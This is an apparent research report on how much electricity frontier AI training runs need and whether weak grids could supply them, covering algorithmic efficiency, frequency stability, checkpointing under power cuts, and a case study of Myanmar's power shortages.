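The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give rates of about 5, 4 and 20, and the full range that Ho and colleagues report is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. With the 40 percent chip gain, the run could need anywhere from less than 1 MW to 42 MW one year later. Most of that spread comes from k. The Llama 3.1 models produced an unusually low value of k, which makes compute look less useful and so attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this value and could not explain it, but had no strong grounds for excluding those models.

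The Anthropic disclosure also suggests fast progress. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of that. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), this comparison overstates the drop because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

### Gains that may need scale

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms, because some techniques help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Applying the large run's gain to the small one would overstate the small run's efficiency by a factor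 of about 3.6.

Ho and colleagues raise the same problem. Their equation assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, and they did not have enough data to test that.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company compares its own successive models. In another invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If tested at the 2025 scale, they might look 2.5 times as efficient. The two estimates are fairly close because the 2026 run used only three times as much compute.

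A weak grid might limit a developer to a hundredth of the frontier's scale, and Davidson's reassurance doesn't apply to a gap that large. The projection also becomes less reliable with each year, because each step assumes that methods proven in big runs work just as well in a smaller one. One year of sixfold gains takes the example run from 10^26 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25, and a second takes it to about 2.8 × 10^24. A fall from 59 MW to about 7 MW in one year is plausible if the sixfold rate is right. Applying the same factor again, to get below 1 MW the year after, is much less safe.

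### The experiments behind a run

The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public.

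Suppose a developer makes one 59 MW run of 90 days each year and has OpenAI's ratio of total research compute to final-run compute. The run takes 70 million H100-hours, so the whole year's research takes about 730 million. That is about 83,000 chips running all year, which would need about 152 MW. With MiniMax's ratio, the year-round demand would be about 65 MW. Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure money rather than operations, and that chips do less useful work per hour in experiments than in final runs. This matters less for electricity, because a developer has to power a chip for as long as it rents it.

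The two Chinese companies' accounts also allow a rough estimate of a smaller competitor's power needs. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing in a year. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that pays for 5,000 to 11,000 H100-class chips running all year, or 10 to 20 MW of facility power. Z.ai's $216 million comes to 15 to 30 MW. By the same method, OpenAI's $5 billion comes to at least 350 MW. That is believable, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the company's data center capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later. By the end of 2025 it had 1.9 GW, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The cluster for the example run would need about 2 percent of that capacity, although OpenAI's total also covers the computing that answers its users.

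To some extent, a territory could copy what others have found instead of running most of the experiments itself. Ideas spread through publications, rumors and people changing jobs, and knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The formula gives about 2.4 MW for 90 days for a run of DeepSeek-R1's size.

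Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, can take even less computing. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skill to smaller models from Alibaba. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes less than 10^21 FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s could finish in about three days while drawing roughly 15 kilowatts. This estimate excludes the computing used to produce the tokens and to pretrain Alibaba's models. Smaller copies also perform worse. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter version 28.9 percent.

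Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for having a tenth of the frontier's compute. Distillation might narrow that gap several-fold, but it requires access to the better model, which its developer can keep private or limit to selected customers. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai were both following the frontier, yet each used more than three quarters of its R&D compute on work other than final training runs. A territory training models the way these companies do would need roughly the same 10 to 30 MW all year round, and several times that to do research at the frontier.

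## What limits the size of a computing load on a weak grid?

A grid with 59 MW of spare capacity can still be unable to run a 59 MW cluster. On a small grid with no strong neighbor, the risk of the cluster suddenly disconnecting can by itself limit its size to roughly 8 to 16 percent of the generating capacity running at the time. Fast swings in the cluster's power use or low-capacity lines to its site can lower this limit further, and power cuts slow training.

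### When a large load disappears

The current in a power grid reverses direction continually, completing 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in most countries and 60 in North America. All the large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets this frequency. If users take more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slows them down. If a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the generators speed up.

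Generators run safely only within a narrow band of speeds. On a 50 Hz grid, automatic relays often start cutting off customers when the frequency falls to about 49 Hz. If it falls much further, or rises too high, other relays disconnect the generators to protect them. During a shortage, each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse, so one fault can black out a whole country.

Heavy spinning machines change speed slowly, which gives the operator time. Engineers express this as an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which a generator could deliver its full rated output from its stored energy alone. Two to six seconds is typical. After a sudden loss, the frequency starts to change at this rate:

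rate of change (Hz per second) = 50 × lost power ÷ (2 × inertia constant × grid size)

The 50 is the normal frequency, and the 2 is there because stored energy grows with the square of speed. Grid size is the combined rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a rough estimate, one MVA equals one megawatt.

If a 50 Hz grid has 3,000 MVA of generators running with an inertia constant of 4 seconds and loses 100 MW of load, the frequency rises at 50 × 100 ÷ (2 × 4 × 3,000), or about 0.2 Hz a second. With only 300 MVA running, it rises at about 2 Hz a second. The table also includes the two example clusters for a 10^26 FLOP run, 36 MW on GB200s and 59 MW on H100s.

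| Load lost | 300 MVA running | 1,000 MVA running | 3,000 MVA running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.21 Hz/s | 0.06 Hz/s | 0.02 Hz/s |
| 36 MW | 0.75 Hz/s | 0.23 Hz/s | 0.08 Hz/s |
| 59 MW | 1.23 Hz/s | 0.37 Hz/s | 0.12 Hz/s |
| 100 MW | 2.08 Hz/s | 0.63 Hz/s | 0.21 Hz/s |

The rate of frequency change that a grid can tolerate depends partly on its relays. Many small generators have a relay that disconnects them when the frequency changes quickly, since a quick change can mean that they have lost their link to the main grid. In Britain, the older relays acted at 0.125 Hz a second, while the newer setting is 1 Hz a second for half a second. Losing a 100 MW load would set off only the older relays on the 3,000 MVA grid, but both kinds on the 300 MVA grid. On the smaller grid, the frequency would pass 51.5 Hz in about three quarters of a second, while turbines need several seconds to cut their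 output. Many larger generators also disconnect at that frequency, and if too many generators disconnect at once, the surplus of power becomes a shortage.

South Australia's grid frequency collapsed in September 2016, when storm damage led to the loss of the state's main link to the neighboring state while it was importing much of its power. Frequency fell by about 6 Hz a second, according to the Australian market operator. Automatic load shedding could not keep up, and the whole state lost power.

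Rearranging the formula gives the maximum size of a single load. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, keeping the frequency change below 1 Hz per second limits any single load to 16 percent of the running generation. A more cautious limit of 0.5 Hz per second allows 8 percent. On a 300 MVA grid, those limits are 48 MW and 24 MW, so the H100 cluster is too big under either, and the GB200 cluster fits only under the 48 MW limit.

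These percentages are rough. They describe only the first moments after a loss and assume ordinary spinning generators, whereas solar panels and most batteries contribute no spinning mass. A grid that shares its frequency with a large neighbor also shares the neighbor's inertia, so even a tiny territory could host a large load while the two stay connected. The same cluster would disturb the invented grid more at night, when that grid has power to spare, because its operator would normally run fewer generators.

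### Two losses in Virginia

A data center can disconnect from the grid even when none of its equipment has failed. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Virginia did so within 82 seconds, although the utility had disconnected none of it. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, traced the loss to a failed lightning arrestor on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. The line short-circuited six times in all as switches at both ends repeatedly reconnected it. Each short circuit lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

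Data centers ride out such voltage dips on batteries or flywheels, which take over instantly. Many sites in the area also had controls that counted the dips. These controls typically move a site to its backup system after three dips in a minute, and it stays there until somebody switches it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours. On a grid where voltage dips are common, a data center with the same settings would disconnect repeatedly.

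A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, after a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reported that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power, the most that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had ever seen. By the preliminary count of Dominion, the local utility, nearly 3,000 MW disconnected first. This drop in load raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,100 MW to disconnect. The line's protection worked as designed throughout. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, complained that the data centers were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

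Frequency rose only slightly in both events, peaking at 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026. PJM belongs to a network that covers most of eastern North America, and within half a minute of the 2026 loss it was sending about 3,200 MW more to its neighbors. An isolated grid cannot export surplus power. The 2026 loss was also under 4 percent of PJM's load at the time, while the 59 MW cluster would be about 15 percent of the invented grid's dry-season supply.

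### The new American rules

American authorities have taken these losses seriously. In May 2026 NERC sent utilities an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), listing seven actions it considered essential. These included calculating how much more load an area could take before its voltage or frequency became unstable, and identifying faults that could make many computing sites disconnect at once. Utilities had to respond to the alert, but the actions were not mandatory. An earlier NERC survey had found that utilities generally lacked adequate methods for such loads. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the drops and oscillations happen in seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

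The U.S. is preparing binding rules for large computing loads. In July, the U.S. energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to submit standards by the end of the year. The standards passed a final ballot in October and would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC planned to leave the most useful rule, a minimum ability to stay connected through a voltage dip, for a standard in 2027. In September, PJM (2026) drafted its own rule, which would make large computing loads stay connected through voltage dips and would let PJM order an existing site that endangered the grid to comply within 90 days or sooner.

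A utility in a fragile state could copy PJM's rule into a connection contract. It would need instruments and engineers to check that the customer's equipment behaved as promised. Judging by the alert, many American utilities were short of the data and procedures for this. The utility would also need a threshold lower than 50 MW. On a 300 MVA grid, a 50 MW site equals a sixth of the running generation, and if it disconnected, the frequency would rise by about 1 Hz a second.

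The same data center can also protect the grid if its owner agrees to lose power first. When a power plant fails, the grid operator has to shed load within seconds, and opening one switch at a data center is quicker than opening a dozen across a city. Homes then keep their power, but the training run stops without warning.

### Chips that work in step

A training run can disturb a grid even when nothing fails. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results and update the model before any can go on. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a large run on H100 chips, which drew close to their full rated power while calculating and could fall close to idle while exchanging results. The cycle repeats anywhere from more than once a second to once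 every few tens of seconds. The chips do this together, so the swings add up instead of averaging out, and in the largest clusters they can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

In the example run, the 32,500 H100s account for about 23 MW of the 59 MW. If they all dropped from full power to near idle, the load would fall by around 20 MW. On the 300 MVA grid, the frequency would start to rise at 0.4 Hz a second and would be 0.2 Hz higher after half a second. That is more than twice the peak rise after PJM's record load transfer. The same rise would happen in every cycle for 90 days.

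The timing of the swings can do harm even where their size would not. Every grid has frequencies at which it tends to oscillate, and swings at those frequencies can build into larger oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found most of the swings in their data at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines resonate below about 1 cycle a second, and neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5. Turbine shafts resonate at 7 and above, where a sustained oscillation can crack them. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 MW at one faulty plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern network that stopped only when operators took the plant off line. They caused no serious disruption there, but on a small grid, much smaller swings could have the same effect.

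Utilities can answer with limits on how quickly a customer's load may change and how far it may swing. Choukse and colleagues tried three ways to meet such limits:

- Software called Firefly gave the chips useless calculations to do whenever their power dropped. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it needed many ordinary processors to watch the chips every millisecond, and a fault in the useless work could crash the real work.
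- A feature built into the GB200 keeps each chip's power above a set floor. With the floor at 90 percent of rated power, a simulation of the H100 run used 10.5 percent more energy. The chips can still swing by about 20 percent of their rating, so the feature alone could not keep a 100 MW job within a 10 MW band.
- Batteries or capacitors in each rack store energy during the lulls and release it during the peaks. They waste little and could even lower the peak demand, but enough storage to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive.

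They recommended rack storage for the regular swings and chip controls for starts and stops.

Later work suggests that the regular swings are manageable. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that software much like Firefly removed the training swings at Meta's 150 MW data center, which has 83,000 GB200 chips, while reducing performance by less than 3 percent. The software runs all the time and backs off when it detects that it is slowing the real work, so it needs no separate monitoring.

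On a grid that is already short of power, the main objection is the wasted energy. If the example run uses 96 GWh, another 10.5 percent is about 10 GWh, or nearly 5 MW continuously for 90 days. The developer would use this energy only to keep the load steady, while the operator cut off power to households.

A large cluster can strain a grid as much by starting up as by disconnecting. Power plants can take from one minute to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia, so the operator has to increase the cluster's load gradually. At 2 MW a minute, the 59 MW cluster would need about half an hour to reach full power, both at first and after each outage.

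Developers can also lower a cluster's power use without stopping the job. When a piece of Meta's electrical equipment nears its limit, the control system lowers the power of all the chips that equipment feeds, and the job runs more slowly. Spreading the cut evenly matters because one slow chip holds up the rest. In a test of the system, low-priority servers cut their power by only about 7 percent. Meta built it to protect equipment at the site, not the grid. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a trial with National Grid and others in Britain in which an AI site reduced its demand at peak times and kept its priority work going. A weak grid could more easily supply a cluster that cut its demand by a few megawatts each evening, but these results don't support counting on a cluster to cut its demand by half.

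### Getting the power to one site

A country's total generating capacity is spread across many places, but a data center needs its power at one site. The lines, switches and transformers between the power plants and the site each limit how much power can reach it.

At the same current, a line carries more power at a higher voltage. A 22 kV line of the kind that supplies a town carries about 15 MVA at 400 amperes, enough for the 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s but not for one ten times as large. A 115 kV line at 600 amperes carries about 120 MVA, and a 230 kV line at 900 amperes about 360 MVA. These limits come from heat, which makes the wires sag, and they apply only to short lines. On long lines, the voltage becomes unstable well before the wires overheat. By a common engineering rule of thumb, a 230 kV line about 480 km long can carry only about 140 MW, and a 115 kV line of that length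 about 35 MW. A working 115 kV line that long could not supply the 59 MW cluster, even in a country with plenty of power.

The substation at the end of the line, which lowers the voltage for local use, also limits the load. A substation with two 50 MVA transformers can supply 100 MVA while both are working. An operator who wants to maintain supply after one fails will promise only 50 MVA, and the towns nearby will already be using part of that. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and buyers often wait two years or more, so a country that loses one may wait longer for a replacement than any training run lasts.

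Power can also go unused because the lines can't carry it to where it is needed. Suppose the dams on the invented grid are in the north and can produce 220 MW, nearby towns use 40 MW, and the only line to the cities carries 150 MW. The remaining 30 MW goes unused even while the cities have blackouts. A data center beside the dams could use it without taking power from homes, but would depend on one river and one group of turbines. A data center in the capital would have several sources of supply, but there would be no surplus for it to use.

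National statistics don't show such details. A country's installed capacity may include plants on unconnected grids, or plants whose only lines run to a buyer abroad. Even on a strong network, the effect of a fault depends on distance. In the 2026 event in Virginia, PJM as a whole lost less than 4 percent of its load, but Dominion's area, where the voltage problems were worst, lost 22 percent. Data centers were concentrated in two counties near one another, so a fault on one line could affect many of them.

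The same problem also occurs inside the data center. Meta's 150 MW site has dozens of main switchboards rated at about 3 MW each. More than half had at least 160 kW to spare, but 13 percent had less than 50 kW. Since the chips in a big job must run at the same pace, the switchboards with the least spare capacity limited every chip, and 5 to 10 percent of the site's power went unused. Meta could move some supporting equipment to another switchboard, whereas a grid operator has to build a line to move power to another city.

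Splitting a training run between several smaller sites would ease the load on each line. It would also reduce the harm from losing any one site, as long as a single fault or a crash of the shared job could not take down all the sites at once.

### Stops and checkpoints

How much power cuts slow a training run depends on how often they come, how long they last and whether anybody gives notice.

When the power fails, the chips lose everything in their working memory, and with it all the work since the last checkpoint, the saved copy of the model. Saving more often reduces the loss, but the chips do little useful work during a save. The best compromise, which the computer scientist John Young derived in 1974, is:

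time between saves = √(2 × time per save × average time between stops)

If a save takes two minutes and a stop occurs every eight hours, or 480 minutes, the formula gives an interval between saves of √(2 × 2 × 480), or about 44 minutes. Saving for two minutes in every 44 takes up about 4.6 percent of the time. A stop comes on average halfway between two saves, so it loses about 22 minutes of work, or another 4.6 percent of the 480 minutes. The total loss is about 9 percent of the time, not counting restarts.

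Restarting can take nearly as much time. Staff have to restart the cooling, replace any hardware that failed to come back on, load the checkpoint and raise the power draw no faster than the grid can handle. The table adds half an hour for this.

| Average time between stops | Best time between saves | Time lost to saves and repeated work | With a 30-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 22 minutes | 18% | 43% |
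| 8 hours | 44 minutes | 9% | 15% |
| 24 hours | 76 minutes | 5% | 7% |
| 7 days | 3 hours 21 minutes | 2% | 2% |

The formula assumes that stops come at random and that a save takes much less time than the gap between stops, so the top row is the least exact. The exact interval between saves matters little. With a stop every eight hours, a developer who saved every 90 minutes instead of every 44 would lose 12 percent instead of 9. Faster storage helps more, since cutting the save time to 15 seconds would reduce the loss to about 3 percent.

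Large training runs stop often even on reliable grids, because faults are common in large clusters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At that rate, if each save took two minutes, saving progress and repeating lost work would take up about 15 percent of running time. Adding a power cut every eight hours would raise this to about 17 percent. Developers already save regularly, so a weak grid adds mainly longer restarts and the hours without power.

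Advance notice of a power cut prevents most of the remaining damage. With even a few minutes' warning, the developer can save once and lower the power gradually, losing only the time the save takes. With one announced cut every eight hours, that is two minutes in 480, or 0.4 percent, compared with 9 percent for sudden cuts. Lowering the power gradually also avoids the shock to the grid of losing the whole load at once. An operator can give this notice when it rations power by a timetable, but not when its lines are attacked. If a cut is sudden, a battery that can power the chips for a few minutes gives the developer the same time to save.

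A power cut usually delays training more through the time without electricity than through lost work. If the power is on for eight hours and then fails without warning for two, the chips have electricity 80 percent of the time. They do useful work for 91 percent of that time, or 85 percent if the half-hour restart is included. With the restart, a 90-day run would take about 133 days, and more than half of the extra 43 days would come from the hours without power.

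### Supply for part of the day

Many weak grids ration power by supplying it only at certain hours. A cluster with power for twelve hours a day does half as much daily work, so the developer can either run it for twice as many days or buy twice as many chips. For the 10^26 FLOP run on H100s, that means 32,500 chips and 59 MW for 180 days, or 65,000 chips and 118 MW for 90 days. One save and one half-hour restart each day would extend the 180-day run to about 188 days.

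Doubling the chips and extending the run use the same energy, 128 GWh by the formula, but doubling the chips also doubles the load during the hours of supply, when households are running their pumps and charging their batteries. It also doubles the load the grid loses if the cluster drops out. On a grid where 59 MW is near the limit, only the longer run is possible. With steady power, a 180-day run would need just 30 MW and half the chips. Part-time supply therefore doubles both the chips and the megawatts needed to meet a given deadline.

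In the 180-day version, 32,500 chips stand idle for 2,160 hours each, or about 70 million chip-hours in total. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, this idle time costs $105 million to $210 million. A government that values the model more than the money could choose to pay that.

Such a government could even train on the invented grid without causing extra blackouts. In the dry season, that grid has 50 MW to spare at three in the morning. If the surplus lasted six hours a night, it could power the 36 MW GB200 cluster, provided that enough generators were running to keep the frequency steady. The 90-day run would then take 360 nights, or nearly 400 with a daily save and restart. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability sixfold each year, a developer who started from scratch at the end of that run could match its result in little more than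 two months of training at night.

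## How much power could Myanmar's grid spare?

Myanmar's grid has no spare power during the day, and nobody has published a figure for its spare power at night. But it generates about six times as much as the invented grid delivers on a dry-season evening, so its operators could supply a cluster by taking power from other customers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips needs 59 MW, about 2.4 percent of the country's average output.

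Officials usually quote a different number from that average. According to Eleven Media's *LNG Power Boost Lifts Daily Output to 3,400 MW, Eases Load-Shedding Nationwide* (2026), the electric power minister, Nyan Tun, told a meeting in January 2026 that the ministry's 70 plants had an installed capacity of 6,725 MW but had been producing only about 3,000 MW. A new supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) had then raised output to about 3,400 MW, or 60,000 MWh a day. But 60,000 MWh a day is an average of 2,500 MW, so the 3,400 MW must be a peak.

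The average over a whole year is probably lower still. In June the ministry stated that the grid loses 18.38 percent of its electricity, or 3,559 GWh a year (Asia News Network's *Myanmar Ministry of Electricity and Energy has issued a call to stop* (2026)). These figures imply yearly generation of about 19,400 GWh, an average of roughly 2,200 MW. The losses alone average about 400 MW, nearly seven times the cluster's demand. But some of that is lost as heat in old wires and some is stolen, and the ministry cannot redirect either to a data center.

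### How the output fell

The grid was growing until the army seized power in February 2021. According to the World Bank's *Myanmar Energy Sector Update* (2024), generation rose from 15,965 GWh in the 2015/16 fiscal year to 23,643 GWh in 2020/21, when output averaged 2,700 MW. Peak output reached a record 3,997 MW in May 2021, but by early 2024 it had fallen to its level of eight years earlier.

Gas accounts for much of the fall. VPower, a Hong Kong company, ran about a third of the country's available gas capacity in 2021. That July it switched off two LNG plants near Yangon, of 350 MW and 400 MW, citing the falling currency, scarce foreign exchange and the high price of LNG. Its capacity in Myanmar fell from 1,310 MW in early 2021 to 109 MW in 2023. Output from Myanmar's own gas fields was also declining, and the government sells much of it to Thailand and China. Most state-owned gas plants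 stood idle in 2024 because the ministry gave the little gas it had to private plants that leak less and that it often has to pay anyway. Sanctions also played a part. The turbine maker could not provide support or spare parts for a new 135 MW plant in Kyaukphyu, on the west coast, and the plant kept stopping.

The LNG capacity that opened in January 2026 is probably not all new. The state outlet Myanmar Digital News names two plants, at Thakayta and Thanlyin, which together produce 500 MW. VPower's two closed plants were at Thaketa (another spelling of Thakayta) and Thilawa, next to Thanlyin. If these are the same plants, Myanmar recovered 500 MW by buying fuel and could lose it again when it runs short of dollars or tankers. Nighttime lights in the industrial zones brightened early in the year but faded by March. The World Bank's *Myanmar Economic Monitor* (2026) attributes the fading to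 new power disruptions linked to the war in the Middle East.

Running the dams harder to replace the missing gas also added wear to old structures and turbines. Myanmar has 3,262 MW of installed hydropower. The largest plant, Yeywa, is rated at 790 MW but ran at 40 to 60 percent of that in 2024, or about 320 to 470 MW. Several smaller dams generated power only intermittently, partly because their staff had moved to safer towns.

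Fighting has also cut working power plants off from their customers. Soon after the coup, armed groups or the army destroyed lines from the three Baluchaung dams, which have a combined capacity of 243 MW and had supplied the capital, Naypyidaw. In 2024 two of the three were producing nothing. By January 2025 the destruction of 14 transmission links had removed 1,009 MW from the grid, according to the ministry's figures in The Star's *Myanmar junta says rebel attacks and gas shortages worsen power crisis* (2025). For all of 2025 the ministry reported a drop of about 1,570 MW from wrecked lines, natural disasters and less gas from the offshore Yadana field. These are one side's figures, but other evidence also points to the risk from fighting. The World Bank found in 2023 that about 77 percent of the country's power plants were within 10 kilometers of a place where people had died in the conflict.

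Repairing a line is the fastest way to get power back. In November 2026 engineers restored the line between Taungoo and Tharyarkone, which added 200 MW, according to a headline on Myanmar Energy Monitor's *Power and electricity* page. New plants take much longer and often aren't built. Satellite radar shows that work on the 280 MW Upper Yeywa dam dropped off after 2021 and had not recovered by early 2026. Developers completed only one of 30 solar plants that the previous government put out to tender in 2020.

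### How short the grid is

On March 18, 2026, the ministry put demand at 4,660 MW and said it could distribute about 3,600 MW, or 77 percent of that (Eleven Media's *Rolling Power Distribution to Be Implemented Amid Rising Electricity Demand* (2026)). It called the demand figure a daily average, but both figures more likely describe hours of high demand, because 3,600 MW around the clock would be 86,400 MWh a day, far more than the minister had reported in January. In May the ministry said it could meet about 70 percent of demand, which was growing by about 15 percent a year (The Star's *Myanmar struggles to meet rising electricity demand*).

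The World Bank's estimate in June was worse: roughly 3,000 MW of supply, meeting only half of demand. The Bank took the supply figure from a state newspaper, and it matches output before the LNG plants started. The estimate of half also resembles a figure from late 2024, when the ministry was meeting less than 50 percent of demand, according to The Nation's *Myanmar meets less than 50% of power demand*. The ministry's more recent percentages are probably more accurate for spring 2026, though they may leave out demand from people who aren't connected to the grid. Even by the ministry's March figures, the grid was short by about 1,060 MW, 18 times the load of the 59 MW cluster.

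The shortage returned early this autumn. On October 5 the ministry began rotating power supply across the country because the rains had ended and a strong El Niño was raising temperatures and demand. It warned that without this rotation, power plants might shut down suddenly and the whole national system could fail (Xinhua's *Myanmar begins rotational power distribution amid rising dry-season demand* (2026)).

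In Yangon, the largest city, the utility divided customers into two groups that take turns receiving power in four-hour blocks from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. Both groups have power overnight, so each is scheduled to get 16 hours a day, according to the exile broadcaster DVB (2026), though the utility reserved the right to change the hours. That is twice what Yangon was getting in January 2025, when the timetable was four hours on and eight off.

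The Ayeyarwady Region, the delta west of Yangon, gets much less electricity. Its timetable since October has been two hours on and six off, or six hours a day, and residents told DVB they doubted they would get even that. Only about 28 percent of the region's households have electricity. In the delta town of Myaungmya, people were reportedly getting 15 minutes a day in mid-October.

The rotating power cuts also cause further outages. When power comes back, people charge their batteries and switch on everything at once, and the surge can trip the supply again. In November the ministry asked customers to turn off their switches during cuts and to restart appliances one at a time. According to DVB, Aye Kyaw, a deputy minister, told parliament the same month that people could expect regular supply only around 2035 or 2045. The government projects a 30 percent shortfall for the next hot season,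 in early 2027.

### Customers with power all day

Some customers escape the rationing. When the ministry announced the cuts in March, it exempted anyone who gets LNG power over a direct line. Nineteen business groups in Mon State, in the southeast, reportedly have power 24 hours a day. This is a change of policy from 2024, when the authorities put households first and factories got less than two hours of power a day. World Bank surveys show some of the effect. The share of firms with outages fell from 64 percent in October 2025, when a typical outage lasted four hours, to 44 percent in March 2026.

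A data center with official backing would presumably get the same treatment as those factories. The 59 MW cluster would use about 12 percent of the LNG plants' output. The grid could also withstand its sudden disconnection, since with 2,500 MW of generators running, the cautious limit of 8 percent for a single load is about 200 MW. That limit would shrink if damaged lines split the grid.

Price would not be much of an obstacle either. Large industrial users pay 900 kyats per kilowatt-hour, about 43 U.S. cents at the official exchange rate. The example run would probably use 96 GWh, which would cost about $42 million at that rate, compared with $105 million to $210 million to rent the chips for 90 days. The kyat is worth less on the open market, so a buyer with dollars might pay less. The head of Yangon's electricity utility has said that the utility loses money on LNG power even at 900 kyats,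 so the government would subsidize the run.

Diverting 59 MW would mean longer power cuts for other customers. Households used 68 percent of the country's electricity in late 2024, and the grid has about 6.9 million customers. If nearly all of those are homes, each gets about 180 watts on average after losses, so 59 MW is all the electricity that roughly 330,000 homes receive. If the loss were spread across all customers, it would be hard to notice among the existing cuts.

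Myanmar's grid is most likely to have spare power at night. Since August, large industries have paid a third less for electricity between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., a discount meant to move their demand out of the daytime (Xinhua's *Myanmar introduces discounted nighttime electricity tariffs for large industries* (2026)). The discount and Yangon's uninterrupted power at night suggest that the grid has idle plants for about six hours a night, as the invented grid did.

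But a plant that sits idle at night may have no energy to spare. A hydropower plant that stops at night saves its water for the next day, and in the dry season the ministry has to make the reservoirs last until June. A cluster that ran on hydropower every night would leave less water for the evenings. Running a gas plant at night would likewise leave less fuel for later if gas is scarce. Surplus power is likely only in the rainy months, when some reservoirs may be full enough to spill.

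### Areas beyond the national grid

According to the minister, about 70 percent of the population has access to electricity. The rest live mostly in villages that never had a connection, or in areas where the war has cut it. In 2023, Chin, Rakhine and Kayah states had power cuts that lasted all day. The towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw, in northern Shan State, got power back only in September 2026, after more than two years without it. In the far south, local generators supply towns such as Dawei, which loses power whenever the generators fail.

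Some villages have small solar grids. The World Bank surveyed 93 of these grids in 2024 and found that 29 provided power around the clock, which the national grid could not do. They each served about 195 households, so a typical one could perhaps run a few servers.

Armed groups govern territory along the Chinese border that gets its electricity from China. The best known of these areas are Wa State, which the United Wa State Army runs almost as a separate country, and Kokang, the base of the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA). Medium-voltage lines connect both areas, and the border town of Muse, to the Chinese grid. The groups also act as utilities. In November the MNDAA ordered households in Kutkai and Hsenwi, two towns it controls, to switch to prepaid meters.

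Nobody has published the capacity of these links, but their voltage allows a rough estimate. Medium voltage in China usually means 10 to 35 kV. At 400 amperes, a short line carries about 7 MVA at 10 kV and 24 MVA at 35 kV. A group with several lines might therefore get tens of megawatts, part of which existing users already take. There is no high-voltage line that could bring in much more. Chinese electricity exports to Myanmar rose 88 percent in the first ten months of 2026, but that figure covers every buyer in the country.

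Armed groups also control the area around Shweli 1, a 600 MW dam near the Chinese border that is among the most reliable power plants in Myanmar. Its contract sends 200 MW to China and 400 MW to Myanmar's grid. A data center beside the dam could in theory have more power than anywhere else outside government control, but operators in China run the plant remotely, so whoever controls the area would still need China's consent.

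### When Thailand switched off the border towns

Several Myanmar towns on the Thai border bought electricity from Thailand. Some, especially Myawaddy, had become centers for scam compounds, guarded sites where criminal gangs force workers, many of them trafficked, to defraud people online. On February 5, 2025, Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority switched off the supply at five points that fed Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu. Thai officials said these points supplied about 20 MW in total. Thailand also stopped fuel deliveries and cut internet links.

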